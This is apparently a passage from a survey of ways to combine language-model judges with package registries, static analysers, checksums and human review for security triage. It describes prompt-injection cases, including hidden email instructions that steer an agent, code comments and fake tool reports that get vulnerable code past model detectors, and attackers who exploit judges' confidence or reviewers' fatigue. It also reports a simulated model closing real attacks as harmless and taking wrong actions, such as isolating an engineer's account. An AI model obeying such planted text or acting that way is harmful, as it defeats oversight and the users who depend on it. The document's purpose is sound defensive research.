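Matched pairs make a fairer comparison. On pairs of web pages with and without an injection, GPT-5.5 had 98% recall and a 21% false-positive rate, so it judged both pages correctly in at least 77% of pairs. On pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, GPT-5.2 judged both functions correctly in 21% of pairs when it saw each function alone. The models differ, and the web-page test excluded injections that strong models tend to miss. Even so, the gap is large, and it favors prompt injection over code, the opposite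 of what Trend Micro reported.

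## Combining judges with rules, databases and program analysis

Adding more judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. A package registry, a checksum or a trace of how data moves through a program can supply facts that none of the judges has. How much these sources help depends on which decisions the model still makes and how it uses their output.

### Looking up package names

An ordinary program can check a language model's code for invented packages without a judge. If the code imports "cv2" and "vectorcache", the program should flag only "vectorcache", a name that models have made up in tests.

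1. The checker extracts the imported names and drops modules that come with Python itself.
2. It converts import names into package names where the two differ. For example, cv2 comes from a package named opencv-python.
3. It looks up each package in PyPI, the public registry for Python.
4. It flags every name that PyPI doesn't list, which in this case is vectorcache.

In *Names Can Hurt* (August 2026), Raj and Sahu connected a checker of this kind to a small Llama model. When the checker flags a name, the model writes the code again, and after repeated failures a larger Llama model takes over.

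Most of the early false alarms came from the first two steps. The original version searched the model's whole reply for package names and picked up ordinary words such as "and" and "github". With that version, the small model used up its attempts on 79% of prompts. Searching only the code reduced this to 57%, and adding a list of 24 import names with their package names reduced it to 30%. The prompts differed somewhat between versions, so these figures show only roughly how much each change contributed.

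The checker also examines names that PyPI does list. A small trained classifier looks at the name and the package's registry entry, for example whether it links to a GitHub page. Over 385 runs, the checker raised 179 flags, including 90 on names in the registry that a lookup alone would have passed. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as low-quality lookalikes or as squats, which are packages that someone registers under a name others are likely to use by mistake.

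That count probably overstates the danger. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, but programs normally import the image library Pillow as PIL. The checker consults its list of import names only when PyPI has no package with the name being checked, and PyPI does have a package named "pil", so the checker never matched the name to Pillow. The names faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage are also the normal import names of well-known libraries. Together with pil, they account for 54 of the 90 flags, and many of those 54 may be false alarms on correct code. Other flagged names, such as fastyaml and aiworkflow, don't obviously correspond to another library. Raj and Sahu did not check whether any of the packages were harmful.

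Checking the registry first is meant to protect against an attacker who registers a package named cv2. A checker that consulted its own list first would approve the name, and a developer who typed "pip install cv2" would get the attacker's package. Treating import statements and install commands differently would probably be better, since importing PIL is correct but installing "pil" may fetch the wrong package.

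The classifier did only as well on small test sets as a one-line rule that flags any package with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link. An attacker can easily evade that rule by adding a link.

Switching to the larger Llama model fixed only 14 of 85 failures. Raj and Sahu attribute this to shared errors, since both models often invented the same names. However, some of the repeated failures may be false alarms, because the checker could flag correct code that imports PIL, whichever model wrote it.

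### Probabilities for suspicious packages

A package that someone registered last month might be an attack or a new project. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, June 2026) therefore replaces the yes-or-no flag with a probability. Each rule starts with a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose mean is a / (a + b). The numbers a and b work like counts of earlier correct flags and false alarms.

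| What the checker finds | Starting distribution | Probability of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No such package in the registry | Beta(98, 2) | 0.98 |
| No such package, but a registered name differs by one character | Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 |
| A package less than 180 days old with a single release | Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 |
| A package less than 180 days old with no author | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 |
| A package less than 180 days old with almost no description | Beta(2.5, 7.5) | 0.25 |

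If several rules apply, the checker uses the highest probability. A team can then set separate thresholds, such as 0.20 for review and 0.90 for blocking.

Hillah and colleagues illustrate this with pyzenith, a real package from December 2025 that lists no author. When a prompt asked for it by name, all six models in the study imported it. A plain lookup would pass pyzenith. The calibrated checker gives it a probability of 0.30, so a person would review it while the build continued. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the rule's distribution becomes Beta(3, 8) and its probability drops to 0.27. After 20 false alarms, it would be 0.10. Hillah and colleagues do not suggest that pyzenith is malicious.

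On 1,734 code samples, the registry rules had 95.6% precision and 88.1% recall. Adding the rules for young packages lowered precision to 91.5% and left recall unchanged. The extra rules flagged pyzenith six times and one other package four times.

These results can't show whether the extra rules are worthwhile, because the ground truth also came from the registry. Any package that existed counted as harmless, so the ten flags were wrong by definition, and a plain lookup would have scored 100% on both measures. Hillah and colleagues also acknowledge that they set the probabilities for young packages by engineering judgement.

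All the invented packages came from 600 samples whose prompts asked for a niche or made-up library. The 1,134 samples from ordinary programming tasks contained none, whereas Churilov found that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented. In either case, the lookup takes little enough computation to run every time. But it can't detect when an attacker has compromised the dependencies of a trusted package.

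### Sorting a static analyser's alarms

A static analyser, which inspects code by fixed rules without running it, can trace data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, such as a database query. It often can't rule out impossible paths, so it reports many of them.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) gives an example from a Java benchmark. A program puts three texts in a list: "safe", the user's input and "moresafe". It deletes the first text and inserts the second of the remaining two, which is always "moresafe", into a database query. The analyser detects only that the user's input went into the list and that something from the list reached the query, so it raises an alarm. A model that follows the list operations can dismiss the alarm.

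Their system, ZeroFalse, divides the work between programs and a model:

1. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, scans the project and reports each suspicious path.
2. A program collects the code along that path, including the relevant parts of other functions.
3. Another program builds a prompt from the path, the code and 10–20 rules about this type of flaw.
4. The model decides whether the alarm is real and returns its verdict in a fixed format.

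The model only filters the analyser's alarms, so it can't recover flaws the analyser missed. The share of all flaws that developers see is the analyser's recall multiplied by the share of real alarms the model keeps. If an analyser finds 74% of the flaws and the model keeps 88% of those, developers see about 65% of all flaws.

Agrawal and Ahi (2025), in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, reported that adding a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the analyser Semgrep cut false alarms on 25 open-source projects from 225 (out of 350 alarms) to 20. In one case, Semgrep warned that a user's input could alter a database query. The model dismissed the alarm because the program first converted the input to a whole number, which can't contain the characters needed for an attack.

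Agrawal and Ahi report that SAST-Genius had 100% recall on 170 known flaws. But SAST-Genius also reported exactly 170 real flaws, so the test set contains none that it missed. It also found 45 more real flaws than Semgrep, so it does more than sort alarms. The results therefore don't show how safely the model dismisses alarms.

ZeroFalse gives a clearer count, though from only 58 alarms in seven real projects. GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms and kept all 23 real ones. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat a false alarm as the positive case, so their recall is the share of false alarms removed. With only 23 real alarms, the true rate of dismissing real flaws could still be as high as about 12%. Two projects produced 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real ones, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

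Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept every real alarm but removed only 8 false ones. The small open model gpt-oss-20b removed 33 false alarms but dismissed 5 of the 23 real flaws.

The most useful test is in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, January 2026), which used 433 alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reviewers there had already found that 328 were false and 105 were real. The alarms covered three kinds of bug: using a pointer that points to nothing, reading or writing outside an array, and dividing by zero.

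With a plain prompt, four models removed 26–52% of the false alarms and kept 62–84% of the real bugs. The best hybrid method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug. The model looks up the functions it needs and decides whether those conditions can all hold at once. For example, if a function returns early whenever a number is zero, a later division by that number is safe. LLM4PFA removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept 75–88% of the real bugs.

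With Claude Opus 4, reviewers would have about 112 alarms to check instead of 433. At Tencent's usual 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, that would save roughly 54 to 107 hours, and the model costs about $0.12 per alarm. But the filtering would also remove 13 of the 105 real bugs. Tencent expects such a system to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and no combination of method and model achieved this while removing most of the false alarms.

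The alarms that every method got wrong were in unusually complicated code. The functions had on average 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than those in the whole dataset. Du and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle such code better.

In *SASTBENCH*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) obtained much worse results on a larger and more varied set of 299 real vulnerabilities and 2,438 Semgrep alarms that they assumed to be false. The best agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could browse each project and had a prompt written with expert help. It found 58% of the real vulnerabilities, and only 17% of the cases it flagged were real.

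| Test | Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAST-Genius | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 91% | 100%, by its authors' count |
| ZeroFalse, real projects | GPT-5 | 91% | 100% (23 of 23) |
| Tencent, plain prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 83% |
| Tencent, LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% |
| SastBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 58% |

The models are from the same period, so they probably don't explain the gap between SastBench and the other tests. SastBench gives the agent suspicious locations in the code but not the path the data takes, and it covers 139 types of weakness in 38 languages. Its real vulnerabilities come from a public database, not from Semgrep's alarms, so a simple analyser might never report many of them.

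Using two sources creates another problem, because the two kinds of case differ in ways that a trained system could exploit without understanding the flaws. Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers to tell the sources apart from the text alone, and they regard the classifiers' limited success as reassuring. But on held-out projects, a small neural network found 39% of the real vulnerabilities with 33% precision, almost twice the best agent's precision.

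At Tencent, the same models worked much better with the path conditions than with a plain prompt, which is the strongest evidence that program analysis improves triage. But even with the path conditions, the models discarded at least one real bug in eight, so the results don't support letting a model delete alarms without human review.

### How models treat a tool's notes

Besides flagging possible problems, an analyser can report that something is safe. ZeroFalse, for example, marks steps on a path that might make the user's input harmless. If a mark is wrong, the model should detect the error because it also has the code.

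Liu and Gao, in *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), tested this on 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. They used eleven model configurations from four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI) and ran 16,572 audits. In each audit, the model read one function and decided whether it was vulnerable. The code stayed the same while the accompanying notes changed:

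- no notes
- all the true notes from an analyser that Liu and Gao wrote for the study
- only true notes about the code that the patch affected
- only true notes about other code
- a false assurance that the check missing from a vulnerable function was there
- a false alarm that a check present in a patched function was missing or gave no protection

Reading the function was enough to expose the false notes. One was an assurance that line 12 contained a check, but that line only returned an error code.

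Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by just two percentage points (95% confidence interval from −3 to +7). Showing only the notes about the patched code raised it slightly more, but that gain was not statistically significant either.

Liu and Gao measured the harm from false assurances by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false ones. Four of the seven models they added later lost 13 to 19 percentage points, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 lost the most.

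False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy on patched functions for any of the eleven configurations, and deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. Its answers suggest that this is because it usually looked for the check that a note claimed was missing, and found it. When a note claimed that a check was present, it more often repeated the claim without looking further. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

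Accuracy alone can hide this pattern. A model that flags nearly every function has little room to flag more after a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for patched functions

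If a model followed both kinds of note equally, the two shifts would be the same. For the seven later models, the average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so verdicts moved slightly away from what the false alarms claimed. The difference between the unrounded averages was 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Liu and Gao had set this hypothesis before running those models, which makes the result more convincing.

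The models could often detect false assurances when asked directly. In a separate task, deepseek-chat checked each claim against the code and rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances. A similar distrust of warnings might explain some of the cases at Tencent in which models dismissed real bugs.

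Liu and Gao tried eight ways of making models more careful with the notes. One rewrote assurances as claims to verify, which raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 66 other functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note had no effect. Removing all assurances didn't help when they were false, and it lowered recall by ten points when the notes were true.

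Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. The first call to the model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the code that decides it. The second call audits the function using the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances and made no difference when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

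Some of the 12-point gain for deepseek-chat may come from a hint in the test. With the separate check, it did better than with true notes, when it got about 60% of the same functions right. Every false assurance was about the operations that the patch later fixed, so telling the auditor that the code contradicts the assurance comes close to pointing out the flaw. Mistaken notes from a real analyser would be scattered more widely, and refuting them might help less.

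The study also included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode. A stronger model might check an analyser's guarantees without a separate step. Until someone tests that, a team that passes these guarantees to a judge should verify them first, even though this doubles the number of calls.

Attackers can also supply false assurances. Agrawal and Ahi warn that a comment in the code could instruct the model to dismiss an alarm. Liu and Gao cite a study that used fake tool reports in comments to get vulnerable code past language-model detectors. They also cite a 100-sample study in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

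### Patterns and a model for personal data

A layered detector first searches for items with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and gives the rest of the text to a model. Consider this message:

"Maria Keller paid for order 4471 0823 5519 6601 with card 4111 1111 1111 1111 and asked about her asthma inhaler."

The pattern layer finds two 16-digit numbers and applies the checksum that card companies use. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid card number gives a multiple of 10. The card number gives 30 and the order number happens to give 60, so the pattern layer flags both. The model flags "Maria Keller", "asthma" and the card number, but it passes the order number because the text labels it as an order number.

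The two layers now disagree about the order number, and the system needs a rule to decide. One sensible rule has three parts:

- If a number passes a checksum, mask it, whatever the model's verdict.
- If a number only has the right shape, let the model clear it when the text identifies it as something else.
- If the model flags anything that no pattern matched, mask it.

In this example, the rule hides an order number unnecessarily. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the checksum, so a shop with long order numbers will see this mistake repeatedly. The opposite rule would expose a real card number whenever the model misread the context, which is usually worse. US Social Security numbers have no checksum, and a part number can have the same format, so the model's reading of the context should count for more there. The last part of the rule covers names and illnesses, and also mistyped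 card numbers, which usually fail the checksum.

The possible gain from combining layers depends on whether they miss different items. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio found 70% of the card numbers and a small Qwen model found 54%. If their misses were independent, masking whatever either one found would catch 1 − 0.30 × 0.46, or about 86%. Their false alarms would also add up. Letting a model dismiss weak pattern matches limits these false alarms, as *TIDES* showed for Korean text.

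Running the patterns first also protects privacy, because the detector can replace a card number with a placeholder before sending the text to an outside company's model. The detector should probably not add a note that the remaining text contains no card numbers. A model might accept that assurance as readily as the ones in Liu and Gao's study, although they tested only code.

### Limiting what an injection can do

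No registry or checksum can determine whether a sentence in an email is an injection. Some designs therefore assume that a judge will miss attacks, and they restrict what outside text can make an agent do. The simplest design blocks an agent from sending anything once it has read outside text. That would prevent an injection in a calendar entry from making the agent send out the contents of an inbox, but it would also prevent the agent from answering emails.

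CaMeL is more selective. Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user writes, "Send Priya the report she asked for in her last email."

1. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program: find Priya's last email, extract the name of the report, and send that file to Priya.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the report. It has no access to tools.
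3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, fixed rules check whether data from those sources may go to that destination.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it, but it can't add a step to the plan. The attack could still make the model return the name of a different file, such as a salary list. The rules in the last step have to prevent that, for example by allowing a file to be sent only to people who already have access to it. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on someone writing good rules rather than on a model detecting the attack.

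This protection reduces the number of tasks the agent can complete. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The loss is likely to be greater for assistants whose next step often depends on what they read. If a user asks an assistant to deal with the action items in a colleague's email, the planning model can't list the steps in advance, because it has no access to the email.

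CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of an answer. If the user only wants a summary of the email, an injection can still make the second model write a false one. A hallucination judge could check the summary against the email, but it would then have to read the attacker's text too.

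## Combining judges with human review

Registry lookups, checksums and fixed rules leave some questions open, such as whether an employer really uses the "compliance" system named in an email. People can help by deciding the cases that a judge passes on to them and by labeling a sample of cases to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Reviewing what the judge flags

The simplest arrangement is to send every flagged item to a person. Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are real cases. It flags 90 of the real cases and 495 of the harmless items, so reviewers read 585 items instead of 10,000. If they confirm 95% of the real cases and clear 98% of the harmless ones, the team is left with about 86 real cases and 10 false alarms, which raises precision from 15% to 90%.

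Recall falls slightly because the reviewers wrongly clear four or five real cases. They also can't catch the 10 real cases that the judge never flagged.

A team can find those 10 only by also reading unflagged items, of which there are 9,415. A random sample of 300 has a 72% chance of containing none of them, and the team would have to read about 2,400 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling more heavily from items that scored just below the judge's threshold would probably find them sooner. Some of the sample should still come from the rest, because a judge can score an attack far below the threshold.

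### Passing on only the uncertain cases

With selective escalation, the judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest on for review, whichever verdict it leans toward. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for choosing the confidence threshold. The judges in the paper predict which of two answers people would prefer, but the method works for any verdict that comes with a confidence score.

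The probability a model gives to its own verdict is a poor confidence score. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead show the model a few decisions by one human annotator and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with examples from other annotators. They use the average probability across these runs as the confidence score, which falls when the simulated annotators disagree. With five annotators and five examples from each, the average difference fell to about 10 points.

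They then set the threshold in four steps:

1. People label about 500 cases, and the judge gives each one a verdict and a confidence score.
2. A program starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance in a small sample.
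4. If the limit is below the target, the program tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

For example, suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence. If one threshold accepts 200 labelled cases and the judge disagrees with the label on 12, the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If a lower threshold accepts 300 cases and the judge disagrees on 25, the observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so it fails.

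The chosen threshold is guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, to keep disagreement below the target on the cases the judge decides. The other cases go to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a security team would send the case to a person.

With a target of 90% agreement on summaries of online posts, the system decided 56% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Jung and colleagues also tried GPT-4 alone with a threshold based on the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit. It decided 58% of the cases but met the target in only 48% of the splits.

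The cases that the system escalated to reviewers were also harder for people. In a test on chatbot answers, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer when the system gave a verdict, compared with 82% when it abstained. A reviewer's decision on an escalated case is therefore less certain than it would be on a case the system could judge.

Overall agreement is also a weak standard when attacks are rare, because a judge that never flags anything could still meet the target. A security team needs a separate limit on the share of attacks that the judge clears by itself, and enough labelled attacks to test it. To show with 90% confidence that this share is below 5%, the team needs at least 45 labelled attacks, and the judge must clear none of them.

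*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives the judge a second attempt, such as one with search results, before it abstains. The judge can then decide more cases with a similar guarantee. But the method needs the model's internal scores, which providers of closed models may not share.

### When the cases change

Jung and colleagues' proof assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the judge will see. To test a mild violation of this assumption, they calibrated the system on answers from one group of chatbots and ran it on answers from another. The system decided slightly fewer cases but still met its target more than 90% of the time.

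In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes on small models, including new subjects and different proportions of each answer. They set thresholds in a similar way, with a target error rate of 10%. The judge's error rate exceeded the target in 3–5 of 27 tests when the score was trained to predict errors, and in 5–15 when the score was the model's highest probability. A 90% guarantee would allow about three failures in 27 even without any change, so the trained score held up fairly well. However, Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes absent from the labelled data.

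A team can at least watch for such changes. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of verdicts in the latest 50 items with the usual mix. This caught 95–99% of the changes in answer proportions that methods based on confidence or on the text itself had missed. A security judge that flags only a few percent of items would need a comparison over many more than 50 items. When the mix changes, people can label new cases and the team can reset the threshold. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) also recommends recalibrating after a change, and notes that this requires no training. Reviewers still have to spend time labeling the new cases.

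Attackers are a bigger problem because they can choose cases on which the judge is confident and wrong. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, found that sending low-confidence cases to people missed 36–73% of successful plain injections at a 5% false-alarm target. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that a threshold set on ordinary cases "is not a security boundary". Adding a margin for attacks can fix this only if someone has verified a limit on how much an attacker's changes can raise the miss rate, and that limit is below the miss rate the team can accept.

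Relying on a model's confidence can also cause errors with ordinary alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 attacks. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks and did 76 reviews a day. When the model acted alone on verdicts with at least 80% confidence, the system contained only 17 attacks and needed 6 reviews a day. It was faster, at a median of 9 minutes instead of 29, but the model closed some real attacks as harmless. The model also took about two wrong actions a day, such as isolating an engineer's account during an incident.

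A team should probably choose some cases for human review based on the stakes. For example, an agent's request to delete a production database could always go to a person, regardless of the judge's confidence.

### Reviewers' own mistakes

The worked example assumed very good reviewers. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, measured real reviewers in a trial of the company's AI agent. The 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked unaided, and another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. To test how people handle mistakes, the researchers planted one false positive and one false negative in every analyst's queue.

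Of the emails the agent flagged, analysts who saw its verdicts confirmed 88% of the malicious ones but cleared only 46% of the harmless ones. The table applies those rates to the earlier example.

| What happens to the 585 flagged items | Real cases caught | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Reviewers as assumed | 86 | 10 | 90% |
| Reviewers with the trial's rates | 79 | 267 | 23% |

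The last row may be too pessimistic. Analysts in the trial earned four times as many points for finding a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one, which encouraged them to confirm flags. They also worked from screenshots and files instead of their usual tools. But a team that plans for 98% clearance without measuring it could easily get a lower rate.

When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, analysts who saw its verdict were wrong only slightly more often than those working unaided. But when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working unaided. The language models that Liu and Gao tested also accepted false assurances more readily than false alarms.

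Part of that gap may come from the order of the emails. The agent's queue put flagged emails first, so analysts saw the wrongly cleared email later, while the unaided group saw emails in random order. Bono concludes that people should not review emails the agent has judged harmless, because they mostly agree with the agent. That saves a lot of time and accounts for most of the productivity gain in the trial, but it would leave nobody to notice the agent's misses. The trial supports a better option: having people read a sample of the unflagged emails without seeing the agent's verdict, since unaided analysts caught 83% of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared.

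Giving reviewers more material to read doesn't reliably help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a GPT-4 model was right most of the time and let them check its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. In a second experiment, participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This raised accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

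Liu and Gao summarise research suggesting that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but reduce this overreliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. People also defer less if they decide before they see the system's recommendation. A judge that highlights a card number or quotes the sentence that contradicts a summary gives reviewers something they can check in seconds. An explanation of why a function is secure may take as long to check as the function itself.

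The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A review screen with a one-click "confirm" button and a long form for "reject" will therefore probably produce too many confirmations.

Reviewers may not notice that their checks are inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

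Fatigue makes human review less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. The software showed each tester a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

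Anthropic used the study to justify making the classifier the default in its product, and it gave no false-positive rate for the comparison. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, people rejected only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

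In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. They may examine a few larger decisions more carefully than many small ones, though a plan also gives them more to object to.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned off approval requests by allowing every action in advance. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information for the user to judge it. For instance, approving the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that file contains to run.

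If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes less reliable with each one. When all 125 actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% reduced this to 42%. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show what share of actions is best to send to real reviewers. In the same simulation, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by adding harmless actions to the queue.

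None of these studies measured how often people notice an injection in an email or a tool's output. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command, but someone checking for injections may see only what looks like a plausible request from a colleague.

### Correcting the judge's count

People's labels can also correct a statistic. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot reveals personal data, and a judge flags 5.85% of 10,000 replies. If the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, many of those flags are false alarms. The observed rate is

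observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Specificity is the share of harmless items that the judge passes, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. The raw rate of 5.85% was almost six times too high.

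Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty of this estimate. Recall and specificity come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s(1 − s)/h + t² × r(1 − r)/k] / (r + s − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n items, t is the corrected rate, s is the specificity measured on h harmless items, and r is the recall measured on k real cases.

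If people label 100 harmless replies and 100 leaks to measure this judge, the 95% range for the true leak rate runs from 0 to about 6%, which is too wide to be useful. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the harmless replies, because they make up 99% of the data and even a small error in the false-positive rate applies to all of them. Labelling 2,000 harmless replies instead of 100 lowers the upper end to about 2.2%.

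The same 200 labels would be more useful without the judge. If people read 200 randomly chosen replies and found two leaks, the range for the leak rate would be about 0.1% to 3.6%. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge beats human labels alone most clearly when the judge is accurate and about half the items are positive. For rare events, having people label a random sample is often better.

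The correction allows for changes in the share of real cases, but it also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6% and nobody notices, the corrected estimate in this example rises from 1% to about 2.2%. False-positive rates have differed by far more than one percentage point between sets of harmless text.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. The formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is zero for a judge that flags real and harmless items equally often. A small denominator magnifies every error in the measured rates. It can also differ between the models being judged. When one judge marked answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 for those from Qwen 2.5.

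In biology, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A company that compares two chatbots should therefore have people label replies from both. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's denominator and its uncertainty alongside any corrected comparison.

### Rerunning known cases

Thresholds and corrections apply only to the judge that was tested, so a new model or a reworded prompt can make them wrong. Before switching to a new version, a team can run it on a fixed set of cases with known answers.

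Messiaen and Berenstein (2026), in *Who judges the LLM-as-a-Judge?*, describe how the AI testing company Giskard does this for its judge of personal-data leaks:

1. The team saves conversations from simulated attacks, including the chatbot's replies.
2. People decide whether each conversation contains a leak.
3. Whenever the judge's code, prompt or model changes, a program runs the judge on every saved conversation.
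4. The program reports a failure if any verdict differs from the human one.

Because the saved chatbot replies never change, a new failure must come from the judge. One reply might name Maria Keller and her insulin pump, while another gives only the order number. If a new prompt makes the judge wrongly flag the second reply, the team finds out before the judge starts blocking similar replies to customers.

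Giskard adds new test cases from attack exercises, customers' incidents and mistakes found in manual review. It typically adds them before changing the judge, so the team can see whether the change fixes them. Each missed case that a reviewer finds in the sample of unflagged items can therefore also become a permanent test.

Messiaen and Berenstein report no figures for how many faults this has caught, and a perfect result on the saved cases is limited evidence of accuracy. Even if 60 saved cases were a random sample of harmless messages, a judge that classified all of them correctly could have a false-positive rate of nearly 5%. Saved cases are usually not random, because people choose them for being difficult or having caused trouble. A team that keeps rewording its prompt until every case passes may also fit the prompt to those cases, so it needs a separate set of labelled cases to measure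 error rates.

A test can also fail for reasons other than a fault in the new version. A judge may give different verdicts on repeated runs, so a team should rerun a borderline case several times before rejecting a new version. The saved label may also be wrong, as Farrag found for many programs labelled correct. A person should therefore check each new disagreement before the team changes the judge to match the saved label.
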